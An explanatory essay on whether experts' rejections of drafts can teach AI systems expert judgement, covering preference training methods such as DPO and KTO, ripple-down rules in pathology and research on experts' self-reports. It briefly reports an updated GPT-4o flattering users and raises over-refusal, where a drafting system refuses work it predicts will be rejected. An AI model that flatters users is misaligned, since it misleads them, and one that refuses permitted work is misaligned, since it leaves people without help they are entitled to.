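# Can expert rejection decisions teach AI systems what experts would refuse?

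## What an expert's rejection is, and how a model is trained on one

Experts such as editors, engineers and lawyers spend much of their working time judging other people's drafts, designs and contracts, and they often reject one more quickly than they could say what they wanted instead. AI systems now write a growing share of those drafts, and the software around them can log every decision a reviewer makes. Developers would like to train on that log, but it may or may not teach an AI system expert judgement better than a collection of good work does. This question is older than language models. Ripple-down rules, a method for building expert systems, added to a program's knowledge by having a specialist correct its wrong conclusions.

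Take a lawyer who acts for a hospital that is buying record-keeping software. An AI system drafts the liability clause: "The Supplier's total liability will not exceed the fees paid in the previous twelve months." The lawyer reads it and will not have it. This is a *rejection*, an expert's decision not to accept a piece of work or a recommendation put before them. The lawyer could leave any of four records of it:

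- a clause of the lawyer's own, with one cap for ordinary losses and a far higher one for leaks of patient data. An example of the work done as the expert would do it is a *demonstration*;
- a click on a button marked "reject", and nothing else. This is a *bare rejection*, which comes without a correction or a reason;
- a *redline*, the marked-up edit that lawyers send each other. Here the lawyer strikes out "total liability" and writes "liability, except for loss of patient data,", so that the page shows both the old words and the new;
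- a "no" with a reason: the fees are small, and a leak of patient data could cost the hospital many times as much.

The demonstration leaves out the draft, so a reader cannot tell which of the demonstration's features the lawyer would insist on and which are habit. The bare "no" is compatible with almost any fault, such as a cap that is too low, a period that is too short, or a supplier the lawyer dislikes. A redline narrows this down a good deal because the draft differs from the edited version in a single phrase. The draft is then a *near miss*, a wrong example that differs from a right one in only one or a few respects. The reason gives a concern that would apply to other clauses and contracts, provided that the lawyer has named the real one. Experts cannot always do so, because some of what they know is *tacit knowledge*, which shows in what they do but which they cannot fully put into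 words. Tacit knowledge has long been the main difficulty in *knowledge elicitation*, the methods used to get an expert's knowledge into a form that a computer system can use.

An *override* is a rejection in which a professional decides to act against a computer system's recommendation, as a physician does who prescribes a drug despite an alert. A *refusal*, unlike a rejection, means declining to carry out a request at all. If a client asked for a clause that concealed a known defect, the lawyer would refuse, and there would be no draft to reject. The lawyer who rejects the hospital's draft still wants a liability clause. A system that learned from that rejection to decline requests for liability clauses would show *over-refusal*, the refusal of requests that a competent expert would accept.

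### Training on demonstrations and on comparisons

Demonstrations are the simplest to train on. A language model writes text piece by piece, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next piece. *Supervised fine-tuning* trains the model further to reproduce given examples. When the model is trained on a request for a liability clause and the lawyer's response, it learns to give the lawyer's wording a higher probability. In *Lecture 2* of a course on training language models, Nathan Lambert reports that this can work with as few as 1,000 to 10,000 good examples from the relevant field. A thousand liability clauses from a senior lawyer would cost much more than a thousand examples of small talk for a chatbot.

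The alternative is to let the expert choose. Lambert, in *Lecture 8*, asks whether it is easier to write a good demonstration or to decide between a good and a bad example. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) introduced a method for tasks that people can recognise when done well but cannot necessarily demonstrate. Contractors watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better one. Each choice took three to five seconds on average, and about an hour of them taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, for which nobody had managed to write a scoring rule. The raters were deliberately not experts, though, and anyone can see whether a robot has landed on its feet, whereas comparing two liability clauses takes longer and needs training.

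Each such answer is a *preference pair*: two outputs for the same request, one marked as better than the other. Developers use a collection of pairs to fit a *reward model*, a model trained to score outputs as a human judge would, whose scores then serve to train another model. The link between scores and choices is usually the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952. If the reward model gives output A the score *a* and output B the score *b*, the formula sets the probability that the judge prefers A at

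P(A preferred to B) = e^*a* / (e^*a* + e^*b*) = 1 / (1 + e^(*b* − *a*))

Suppose the reward model scores the lawyer's redlined clause at 1.5 and the original draft at 0.5. The difference is 1, and the formula gives a probability of 0.73 that the lawyer prefers the redlined version. With a difference of 2 the probability would be 0.88, and with equal scores it would be 0.5. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the difference between two ratings predicts who will win. Training adjusts the model's scores to make the choices people made more probable under the formula. The penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual choice. In this example the penalty is 0.31. If the two scores were swapped, the penalty would be 1.31 and the adjustment would be larger.

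The next step is *reinforcement learning*, in which the language model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less so. Developers subtract a penalty from the score when the language model drifts far from its starting point, because the reward model's scores are reliable only for text resembling what it was fitted on. At OpenAI, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) set the pattern for this training in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They hired about 40 contractors, fine-tuned GPT-3 on demonstrations for some 13,000 requests, and fitted a reward model to rankings for 33,000 requests. A contractor ranked between four and nine outputs at a time, so a single ranking could yield up to 36 pairs. The contractors preferred the final model's answers to those of the model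 trained only on demonstrations. This is good evidence for adding comparisons to demonstrations, but it does not show that comparisons could replace them, since the final model was trained on both.

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, removes the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the goal just described, a high reward with a penalty for drift, and derive a formula for the best model under any given reward function. The formula can be rearranged to express the reward in terms of the model. Apart from a term that depends only on the request, an answer's reward is proportional to the logarithm of its probability under the model in training divided by its probability under the starting model. Both answers in a pair belong to the same request, so that term cancels, and the remaining logarithmic terms can replace *a*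 and *b* in the Bradley-Terry formula. Training then raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, with larger adjustments where the model currently has the two in the wrong order.

The redline fits this scheme in more than one way. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) points out that a single edit supplies a demonstration (the edited text), a preference pair (the edited text over the original) and a measure of how much the user had to change. These signals can conflict. A busy lawyer may fix only the worst phrase, which leaves the clause better than the draft but still a poor example to copy. A "no" with a reason needs one more step. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022), a language model receives its own first attempt with a person's written criticism and produces several revisions.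 A scoring function picks the revision that best takes the criticism into account, and that revision is used for fine-tuning. This turns the reason into a demonstration, though the expert didn't write it. The method depends heavily on whether the model can act on criticism. When asked to remove offensive words from a sentence, the largest GPT-3 model of the time succeeded in 38.5% of cases and the smallest in 1%.

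### Training on a bare rejection

A click on "reject" can't be used as it stands in any of these methods. A preference pair requires a clause that the lawyer prefers to the draft, and if the lawyer has one in mind, nobody has written it yet. A developer could generate a second draft and assume that the lawyer would like it better, but it may have the same fault.

A related gap is that the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding 10 to every score changes no prediction, and the scale has no natural zero. (Ouyang and colleagues chose one by convention, shifting the scores so that the demonstrations averaged 0.) Pairs alone therefore don't contain the line between acceptable and unacceptable, which is what rejection is about. A reward model fitted to pairs can rank the redlined clause above the draft without indicating whether the hospital should sign either.

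A bare label can directly train a classifier, a model that sorts items into categories and here estimates the probability that the lawyer will accept a given draft. Each training example needs only one draft and its label. The log must include acceptances as well as rejections, because a classifier trained only on rejections would learn to predict rejection every time. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, seems to have used a similar model. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain write in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that the programmer Parth Thakkar found in 2022 that Copilot computed a score from eleven features, including the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion, and showed nothing if the score fell below 15%. Their best guess is that the score estimated the chance of acceptance. A filter like this hides some bad suggestions from the user but does not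 change the model that writes them.

Jackson and colleagues, who work on Cursor, a rival code editor, wanted to change the model itself. They applied reinforcement learning to users' decisions to accept or reject suggestions. In their simplified version, the reward is 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for a suggestion is 0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*), or *p* − 0.25, so showing nothing is the better choice whenever *p* is below 0.25. The retrained model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate, so the number of accepted suggestions barely changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). On these figures, most of the gain came from withholding code that users would have rejected. That is useful in an editor that interrupts people as they type, but it would be much less useful to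 the lawyer, because a drafting system trained this way would refuse to draft whenever it predicted a rejection.

Unpaired methods aim to change how the model drafts. The best known is Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, or KTO (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024), named after two psychologists who studied how people weigh gains and losses. Each training example is one output labelled desirable or undesirable. KTO uses the same logarithm of a ratio as DPO, but compares each draft with a baseline instead of a paired draft. The baseline is an estimate of how far the model has drifted on outputs in general. Training pushes accepted drafts above the baseline and rejected ones below it, and the push fades for examples very far from the baseline on either side. This protects the model from mislabelled data, but Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that the method may also ignore necessary examples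 that are hard to learn. An expert's most instructive rejections could well be among them.

KTO matched or beat DPO in most of the researchers' tests. The most relevant result for rejections came from a model with 7 billion parameters. The researchers discarded 90% of the desirable examples, leaving one for every ten undesirable ones, and the model still outperformed its DPO-trained counterpart. But the training still relied heavily on accepted outputs. To make up for the imbalance, the researchers gave each desirable example 13.33 times the weight of an undesirable one, so accepted outputs made up one eleventh of the data but carried more than half of the total weight. The result therefore doesn't prove that a system can learn from rejections almost alone, and the lawyer's log would need some acceptances too.

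A log can record a rejection when the user made no decision. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes a coding plugin that reports a suggestion as not accepted unless the user presses the Tab key within ten seconds. If a programmer stops to answer the phone, the training data will show a rejected suggestion.

### The popular claim, and three questions

The idea that rejections are the valuable part also has supporters outside research. In *Your prompts are disposable. Your rejections compound*, a newsletter piece from March 2026, Nate B. Jones writes, "The output is disposable. The rejection is the asset." Jones argues that a specialist who finds what is wrong with AI output and explains why creates a new constraint, and that organisations lose almost all of these constraints when each conversation ends. His commentary draws largely on his own working habits.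 It concerns the fourth of the lawyer's records, the "no" with a reason, and does not apply to a button marked "reject". *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (Cheng, 2026), a position paper from the same month, defends the more general thesis that prohibitions are a sounder thing to train on than preferences.

Claims of this kind run together three questions that can have different answers.

1. Can a model predict which pieces of work an expert will reject?
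2. Does training on the rejections improve the work that a model produces?
3. Does the lesson reach cases that no expert has judged?

Reward models can predict the choices of ordinary judges well. The reward models of Ouyang and colleagues correctly predicted 69.6% of choices by contractors whose answers were not used in training, and 72.4% of choices by contractors whose answers were. Two contractors agreed with each other only 72.6% of the time, so there was little room for improvement. However, these contractors were generalists choosing between outputs.

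Training a model on such judgments does not guarantee better work. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, with a training signal that included users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Trial users liked the new version and most of the company's tests looked good, but the model flattered users too much, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists the clicks as one of several changes that may have combined to cause this. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had warned before the launch that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they could say little more than that, and the company released the update because trial users liked it.

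The third question is the hardest to test because it requires cases that differ from the training data in the right way. Ouyang and colleagues evaluated their model on requests from customers whose data they had kept out of training, and the improvement held up, but these were new requests of a familiar kind. If the hospital's next contract is a lease for a scanner, a system that learned from the lawyer's "no" to check whether the cap covers the worst possible loss will help, but one that learned to avoid the words "twelve months" will not. The two systems might be difficult to tell apart on software contracts from the same supplier.

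## Case histories: expert systems built from interviews and from corrections

From the 1970s to the early 1990s, developers put an expert's judgement into a computer mainly by writing it out as rules. An *expert system* contains hundreds or thousands of statements of the form "if these conditions hold, conclude this", plus software that applies them to a case. Some developers obtained the rules by asking experts what they knew. Others had an expert correct the program's mistakes one at a time.

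### Interviews and the bottleneck

A *knowledge engineer*, usually a programmer, questioned the expert and turned the answers into rules. According to Richards (2009), in *Two decades of Ripple Down Rules research*, the standard methods included structured interviews, card sorting and protocol analysis, in which the expert typically thinks aloud while solving a problem. Knowledge could be lost if the expert's description didn't match how they really solved problems, or if the engineer misread the description. *First generation expert systems* (1988), a review of the methods, found that builders tended to overvalue textbooks and experts' own accounts of how they worked.

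Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist who led some of the first expert-system projects, described knowledge acquisition as the field's bottleneck. Richards explains the term as the difficulty of getting knowledge from experts who are unavailable, unwilling or unable to put everything relevant they know into words. The work was slow and required two highly paid people. *Induction of Ripple-Down Rules Applied to Modeling Large Databases*, by Gaines and Compton, reports that the staff of one medical system in Sydney added about two rules a day. At that pace, the 650 or so rules the system eventually contained would take 325 working days. An editorial, *The problem of knowledge elicitation*, described "an army of research workers" looking for better methods, but it was unclear how far industry was using the results. Birmingham and Klinker's *Knowledge-acquisition tools with explicit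 problem-solving models* (1993) still counted the demands on engineers and experts as a central problem of the field.

Not everyone found experts hard to question. D'Agapeyeff's *The nature of expertise and its elicitation for business expert systems* draws on his British company's experience with about 2,000 sets of rules. He proposed that elicitation is relatively simple, rather difficult or virtually impossible, depending on the expert and the expertise. In one informal trial, his company persuaded 18 general practitioners to spend a weekend writing down how they diagnosed four routine conditions. They agreed on draft rules, but these were far from complete. D'Agapeyeff had software to sell, and he admitted that his evidence was mainly anecdotal. Conditions also favoured his engineers, who looked for willing experts and narrow tasks and could change a project's scope if the expert's knowledge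 proved too intangible to program.

His account of the easy projects is still good evidence for the value of criticism. He thought interviews without feedback "a dubious means" of getting rules, and observed that nearly everyone finds it easier to criticise rules than to create them. The engineer would therefore draft some rules for the expert to correct, run the program on new data, and revise the rules as soon as the expert objected to a result. When an unfamiliar combination of facts produced an error, the expert might state, with no apparent effort, a rule involving factors that the engineer had never heard of. Many of these rules applied only to very particular situations. General rules took longer, because the engineer had to run the program on case after case until the expert noticed what several cases had in common.

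### TEIRESIAS: tracing a wrong conclusion to a rule

Randall Davis had automated part of this cycle at Stanford in the 1970s. His program TEIRESIAS worked with MYCIN, an expert system that advised physicians on bacterial infections and antibiotics. In MYCIN, the conclusion of one rule could be a condition of the next, so the rule that produced a wrong answer was not necessarily the one at fault.

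When a physician objected to a conclusion, TEIRESIAS displayed the rule behind it and prompted the physician to judge whether the rule was sound. If the physician approved the rule, one of the facts it relied on had to be wrong, and TEIRESIAS moved back to the rule that had supplied that fact. If MYCIN had missed a conclusion, TEIRESIAS displayed the rules that could have produced it and the conditions that had not been met. After finding the fault, the physician could change a rule or type a new one in ordinary English. TEIRESIAS translated the new rule into MYCIN's format and compared it with existing rules of the same kind. If those rules usually mentioned a condition the new one lacked, TEIRESIAS suggested adding it. It then ran the case again to check that the answer had changed.

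The physician no longer had to search several hundred rules for the mistake, but still had to write a rule that would also work for other patients. This is hard because the rules in such a system interact, and Gaines and Compton note that a small change can have large effects elsewhere. MYCIN never went into routine clinical use, so there is no long record of physicians correcting it in practice.

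### GARVAN-ES1 and the argument about explanations

GARVAN-ES1 went into routine use in 1984 at the Garvan Institute of Medical Research in Sydney, where it added clinical comments to about 6,000 thyroid hormone test results a year. Paul Compton, who maintained it, reports in *Situated cognition and knowledge acquisition research* (2013) that its accuracy rose from 96% to 99.7% over four years while the rule base doubled in size. Gaining those 3.7 percentage points therefore took about as many rules as reaching 96% had. Martínez-Béjar, Benjamins and colleagues, in *A formal framework to build domain knowledge ontologies for ripple-down rules-based systems*, give the same percentages but put the period at about two years.

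Correcting the system brought Compton into regular contact with experts who had just seen it reach a wrong conclusion. They could easily say how one case differed from another, but their reasons depended heavily on what they were correcting. According to *Ripple Down Rules*, a University of New South Wales page on the method that followed, Compton and Jansen argued from this in 1990 that experts never explain how they reach a conclusion, but instead justify it for a particular context.

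According to Martínez-Béjar and colleagues, the context of a correction includes the expert's assumption about why a trainee would have made the mistake. A physician correcting a trainee who suspected the wrong disease will mention the fact that rules out that disease and skip everything they agree on. That reason is a good answer to the trainee, but if an engineer writes it down as a general rule, it will apply to patients about whom nobody would have made that mistake.

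Maintaining one system isn't enough to show that experts never explain their reasoning, and D'Agapeyeff's general practitioners were able to draft rules when asked. Psychologists have since examined self-report under better-controlled conditions. Even if experts can sometimes explain their reasoning, it is still prudent to store each reason with the case that prompted it and to use it only where the same mistake would otherwise occur.

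### How ripple-down rules work

Ripple-down rules turn this advice into a procedure. The expert reads the system's conclusions during ordinary work and intervenes only when one is wrong.

1. The expert rejects the conclusion and enters the correct one.
2. The system identifies the rule that gave the wrong conclusion and retrieves the case for which an expert originally added that rule, known as its *cornerstone case*.
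3. The system lists the differences between the new case and the cornerstone case.
4. The expert selects one or more differences that justify the new conclusion.
5. The system adds these as a new rule, which it will consult only when a later case arrives at the same point by the same route.

Gaines and Compton give an example from the thyroid data. It involves three laboratory measurements: T3, which is a thyroid hormone; FTI, an index of a second thyroid hormone; and TSH, the hormone with which the pituitary gland stimulates the thyroid. The diagnoses have code numbers. Leaving out the branches that don't matter here, the system starts with three rules:

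- **Rule 1.** For every patient, conclude 00 (no thyroid disorder).
  - **Rule 2.** *Except:* if T3 and FTI are both low, conclude 32.
    - **Rule 3.** *Except:* if TSH is high, conclude 11.

Case 41 is a woman with low T3, low FTI and high TSH. All three rules apply to her and the last one takes precedence, so the system concludes 11. Suppose that the correct diagnosis is 15. The cornerstone case of rule 3 is case 25, a woman with the same three results. The differences between them include that patient 41 is sick and patient 25 is not, that the record marks only patient 25 as "ovulatory", and that only patient 41 has an entry for borderline TSH. The expert picks the first difference, and the system adds a rule beneath rule 3:

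- **Rule 4.** *Except:* if the patient is sick, conclude 15.

Patient 25 is not sick and keeps diagnosis 11. The patient in case 2, the cornerstone case of rule 2, is sick, but her TSH is normal, so the system stops at rule 2 without consulting rule 4 and still concludes 32. A sick patient with normal hormone levels still gets 00. "If the patient is sick, conclude 15" would be absurd as a general rule of medicine, but it works here because the system applies it only to patients who would otherwise have received diagnosis 11.

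An exception can also go beside an existing one. Case 79 has low T3 and low FTI but no TSH result, so rule 3 does not apply and the system wrongly concludes 32. The expert now compares the case with case 2 and writes a rule that applies when TSH is missing, the record marks the patient as hypothyroid, and the patient is sick. The system places it next to rule 3, to be tried when rule 3 does not apply. Patient 2 was also sick, so the third condition does not separate the two cases. The expert added it to make the rule narrower.

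The expert's choice of conditions determines how many patients each rule covers. Rule 4 uses only one of the three listed differences, so it covers every sick patient who would otherwise get diagnosis 11, including many whom no expert has seen. If it had used all three, it would have covered few patients besides number 41. The rules in the hand-built thyroid system averaged only 1.3 conditions each, which suggested to Gaines and Compton that the expert tended to make the smallest distinction needed.

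Broad rules like these can apply to cases they shouldn't, and the method only partly prevents this. Compton, Preston and colleagues explain in *Knowledge based systems that have some idea of their limits* that the system checks each new rule against stored cases, and the expert cannot add a rule that would change their conclusions. The original version checked each new rule against only one case. If an earlier patient was sick and correctly received diagnosis 11, but the system did not store her case, rule 4 would now misdiagnose anyone like her without warning. A later version allows several conclusions per patient and checks each new rule against all the stored cases that could reach it. Experts usually produced a sufficiently precise rule after looking at two or three of these cases.

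Sometimes two cases with different diagnoses have identical data. No choice from the list can then separate them, so the expert has to look for something the record left out.

### Thirty years in pathology laboratories

The first large system of this kind was PEIRS, which interpreted chemical pathology reports at St Vincent's Hospital in Sydney from 1991 to 1995. Edwards, Malor and colleagues (1993) presented it in *Peirs* as an answer to the maintenance difficulties that had limited earlier attempts. A registrar, a doctor training as a specialist, wrote about 2,000 rules, all but about 200 of them after the system went into daily use. PEIRS supplied comments for about 100 of the laboratory's roughly 500 daily reports, and a pathologist checked the comments. These figures come from a book appendix, *Industrial Applications of Ripple-Down Rules*, which also reports that PEIRS ended because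 the hospital installed a new information system that could not send cases to it.

Members of the PEIRS group and their associates then founded a company, Pacific Knowledge Systems, to sell the method. Its customers are mostly pathologists who write their own rules after a few days of training. The UNSW page describes one laboratory that had built more than 16,000 rules and used them on more than six million patient reports. According to Richards, a rule takes an average of about one minute of the expert's time, even in systems with thousands of rules. *Experience with long-term knowledge acquisition* (2011) analyses the company's logs and shows that experts went on adding rules for years, and that neither the size nor the age of a system slowed them down. For one set of 3,000 rules, built over eight years, its appendix reports about 28 hours of rule-writing in the first year and 10 hours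 or less in each later year. The total is roughly 98 hours at most, or about two minutes a rule.

The time per rule is so short partly because it excludes the hard part, which pathologists do before they start writing: reading the report, noticing that the comment is wrong and identifying the feature that makes it wrong. They would have read the report anyway, so the extra cost to the laboratory is small, but it would be much larger for a company that had to hire experts to look for errors.

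Laboratories also trusted the results. Beamtree (2023), which now markets the software, describes a study of 7.5 million reports from 12 laboratories between April and September 2011, in which the laboratories sent out 85.4% without a manual check. Pathologists decide which kinds of report need checking, so the percentage measures their confidence in the rules, not the error rate. Most of the figures come from people with a stake in the method, and according to the appendix, Compton has a small shareholding in Pacific Knowledge Systems.

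Unchecked reports are risky when the patient is unlike any that an expert has judged. Compton and colleagues tried a simple safeguard in which the system issued a warning whenever a case contained a value absent from earlier cases that had followed the same path through the rules. When the researchers rebuilt 600 rules of a medical system by hand, the warnings caught every error, but about 40% of cases triggered an unnecessary warning. In larger trials, with a program standing in for the expert, the warnings caught many errors but missed others.

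### Corrections compared with labelled cases

Experts would have little need to make corrections if a program could derive equally good rules from cases with their correct diagnoses. Gaines and Compton examined this with 9,514 cases from GARVAN-ES1. They built each method's rules from the first 8,000 cases and tested them on the other 1,514. The methods included ID3, which learns decision trees, and Gaines's program Induct, which produces ripple-down rules automatically.

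| Method | Rules | Errors on test cases |
|---|---|---|
| Ripple-down rules written by hand | 550 | 2.8% |
| ID3 | 502 | 2.71% |
| Induct | 195 | 2.31% |

The percentages correspond to about 42, 41 and 35 wrong diagnoses, so the methods were similarly accurate. Induct produced a far more compact set of rules, and it could process all 9,514 cases in 154 seconds. Gaines and Compton were not surprised, because the expert wrote each rule in response to a single error, whereas the algorithm had the statistics of every relevant case.

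On this evidence, corrections have no advantage over labelled examples once there are thousands of examples. But Compton and colleagues say they ran a larger set of Garvan cases through GARVAN-ES1 to get consistent classifications. If the 9,514 cases were labelled the same way, which seems likely, then ID3 and Induct were learning to imitate a system that already contained years of expert corrections. All three error rates would then measure agreement with GARVAN-ES1, not how often a physician would have rejected the result.

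Gaines and Compton report that experts at St Vincent's who entered new rules also entered new attributes. Some of these were ranges of existing measurements, which a program could have found with enough data. Others were concepts outside the database, which induction from fixed data could not have found.

Gaines and Compton also had 43,472 cases covering about ten years, so they could test how long a set of rules stays accurate. They divided the cases into eight successive batches and used Induct to derive rules from each. Rules from the first batch had an error rate of 4.34% on the second batch and 12.27% on the eighth. The largest disruption, in 1984, coincided with changes in hospital procedures. Rules from any source go out of date like this. That favours a method that lets experts update the rules as they work, although a laboratory with fresh labels could also rerun Induct.

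The most favourable result for hand-written rules comes from IBM Research, which needed to clean up Indian street addresses. According to the *Industrial Applications* appendix, ripple-down rules and two learned models did about equally well on test data from the same part of India as the training data. The rules did much better on addresses from the whole country, presumably because the people who wrote them understood what an address should look like. This result is relevant to whether a system can apply what experts taught it to cases no expert has judged. But the appendix gives no error rates, and the advantage may not have come from corrections, because the IBM team also used dictionaries and wrote some rules without reference to any case.

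### Why the record cannot settle the question

None of these projects interviewed one group of experts, had a similar group correct a program, and compared the resulting systems. The closest comparison is Compton's reconstruction of GARVAN-ES1, which replaced about 650 rules with 550 simpler ones and raised the pace of adding rules from two a day to ten an hour. But he had already maintained the original for years and had thousands of its cases to work from, so some of the gain may reflect experience. *Assessing Responses to Situated Cognition*, which discusses ripple-down rules among other responses to arguments like Compton and Jansen's, concluded that an experiment was still needed to judge how well they work.

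The successes may also be partly due to the people involved. In all but one of the industrial applications the appendix lists, a key person had worked with ripple-down rules before. Projects led by enthusiasts probably get more attention and patience than average, and failures are less likely to appear in such a list.

Most of the well-documented systems did a narrow kind of work. A thyroid case is a short list of measurements with about 60 possible diagnoses, so the expert can correct an error by choosing from lists. The company Erudine used the method to reproduce the behaviour of old business software, where the correct output could be very complex. Erudine later closed, apparently because large debtors did not pay. A speculation in the appendix is that the technology may also have struggled, because the analyst had to construct the correct output, which was a major task in addition to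 identifying the feature that called for it. The hospital's lawyer would have the same trouble, since a liability clause can't be picked from a list.

The pathologists, too, always gave more than a rejection. If the expert had only rejected diagnosis 11 for case 41, the system would have had no replacement diagnosis. With the correct diagnosis but no distinguishing feature, it could have stored case 41 as a special case but could not have identified which later patients to treat the same way. The feature was meaningful only in comparison with case 25, for which the old rule had been right. The lawyer's redline with a reason provides nearly the same information, and researchers now train language models on similar material. But the redline lacks a counterpart to case 25, which would be an earlier contract in which the rejected clause was acceptable.

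## Psychological studies of what experts can report about their judgements

The pathologists' corrections worked because the software listed candidate features and the experts could name the one that made a conclusion wrong. A lawyer who rejects a clause has no such list. When asked why, the lawyer will nearly always have an answer, but it may not describe what prompted the rejection. Psychologists have argued since the 1970s about when such answers are accurate.

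### Explaining a choice afterwards

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements. In one of their studies, 52 shoppers compared four pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the interviewer asked about it directly, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

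Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people answer such questions by working out what could plausibly have caused the choice. In a further experiment testing this, women read a long file on a job applicant in which the researchers had varied five facts, such as whether she was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. The readers rated the applicant and said how each fact had affected their ratings. Observers who had never seen the file guessed what the effects would be. For ratings of how likeable, sympathetic and flexible the applicant was, the readers' accounts bore little relation to the true effects (the correlations were −0.31, 0.14 and 0.11). For intelligence the correlation was 0.94, but the observers' guesses reached 0.98. Readers and observers seemed to rely on the same common beliefs, which happened to be right about intelligence. Critics who reanalysed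 the data objected to the statistics and found signs that the readers had some access to their own reasoning.

The intelligence result is the most relevant to experts. Nisbett and Wilson expected people to explain their judgements accurately wherever a culture or profession specifies which facts should lead to which judgement, giving admissions officers and car mechanics as examples. They also discuss studies that compared the weight clinical psychologists and stockbrokers said they gave each piece of information with the weight estimated from their decisions. The discrepancies were serious, but almost all the studies found some agreement. Nisbett and Wilson thought the experts were probably remembering rules they had learned in training.

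They acknowledge that their experiments have limits. They deliberately chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. The studies also could not show that people are never accurate.

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) studied this question in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, using a method they call choice blindness. Participants pick the more attractive of two photographed faces. The experimenter then uses sleight of hand to give them the other photograph and asks why they chose it. Most people miss the swap and explain a choice they did not make. The researchers found very few differences between these explanations and explanations of real choices. A fluent and specific reason is therefore weak evidence that the speaker has identified the cause of their choice.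 The rate of missed swaps probably does not carry over to experts, since a lawyer would be much harder to fool with a swapped contract than a student with a swapped photograph of a stranger.

### Thinking aloud

Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, replied that the accuracy of a report depends on what the person was attending to and when the researcher asks. In their model, people can report whatever is in short-term memory. Saying it aloud, or putting a mental image into words, leaves the course of thought unchanged. Explaining it can change the course of thought, because the person has to produce information that the task did not require. If the researcher asks later, the person must search long-term memory and may find it easier to infer an answer.

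They argued that participants could not have answered many of the questions in Nisbett and Wilson's review from memory. For example, one experimenter asked people why they had accepted more electric shock than average. They had never compared themselves with the average, so they could only speculate. When researchers asked people during a task or immediately afterwards, their reports closely matched their behaviour. In one card-sorting experiment, participants put the card where they had said they would on all but 11 of 34,408 trials. In another, their reasons were consistent with where they put the card on all but 2 of 1,962 trials. But sorting cards by a rule is a very simple task, and resembles thyroid diagnosis more than contract drafting.

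This model underlies protocol analysis, the think-aloud method that some knowledge engineers used. Ericsson and Simon (1998), in *How to Study Thinking in Everyday Life*, recommend starting with a warm-up such as multiplying 24 by 36, so that participants get used to muttering "carry the 2" instead of explaining the arithmetic. They had reviewed more than 30 studies consistent with their view that thinking aloud does not change the sequence of thoughts. Asking people to describe and explain their thinking, however, often changed their performance, mostly for the better. Later researchers found that thinking aloud can make people do worse on some tasks, including face recognition and insight problems. *A comparison of concurrent and retrospective verbal protocol analysis* (2000) found that reports made during a decision generally revealed more about its steps than reports made afterwards.

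Even good protocols leave out some of a person's thinking. According to Ericsson and Simon, the intermediate steps of recognising something do not normally enter short-term memory, and with practice other steps stop entering it too. In one experiment, people who kept practising a word list for ten rounds after they had learned it were less likely to report the associations that had helped them. An expert who rejects a familiar kind of bad clause at a glance may be able to report only the verdict. Experts can report more when a task requires planning. Chess experts choosing a move in an unfamiliar position voice plans and evaluations, and Ericsson and Simon took this as evidence that the experts' thinking had not become automatic.

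An experiment from the 1970s resembles a reviewer writing a comment for someone else to apply. Participants learned to sort items and wrote down the rule they were using. A week later they sorted the items again using their written rule, and strangers sorted them using the same rule. The participants' second sorting agreed more closely with the strangers' sorting than with their own first one. The results were all similar, but the participants had evidently known something they did not write down. Their written rules left out the most when they were midway through learning and their hypotheses were most complicated.

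### What to expect when a lawyer explains a rejection

Suppose a developer asks the hospital's lawyer, "Why did you reject this?" On Nisbett and Wilson's account, the lawyer will give a reason that the profession accepts as a good one, and that a colleague could have given after only hearing the draft described. The reason should be accurate when the draft has a textbook fault, but unreliable when the real cause was the draft's place in the pile or a contrast with the previous draft. Nisbett and Wilson also expected people to overlook *nonevents*, such as an acquaintance not acting friendly. Similarly, a lawyer might be uneasy about a contract because it omits something, but blame a clause it contains.

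In Ericsson and Simon's model, the accuracy of the lawyer's stated reasons depends on how they are collected. Remarks that the lawyer mutters while reading should record the actual concern, if there was one to attend to. A question about a particular clause can also work if it is asked promptly. A form completed on Friday about the week's rejections would mostly collect inferences about the reasons. A developer could test both accounts by asking a second lawyer, who has seen only a summary of each draft, to guess the first lawyer's reasons. If the guesses predicted the first lawyer's decisions as well as the stated reasons did, the stated reasons would add little to what the profession already knows.

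Neither account settles whether a reason is useful for training, because a reason can misdescribe the lawyer's thinking and still be right about the draft. The lawyer may have disliked the clumsy wording and only afterwards noticed that the cap was too low, but a system that learned to check the cap would still have learned something useful. So even if experts justify their conclusions instead of explaining them, as Compton and Jansen claim, their reasons can still be useful for training. But if the stated reason also applies to drafts the lawyer accepts, the system learns a rule that the lawyer does not follow.

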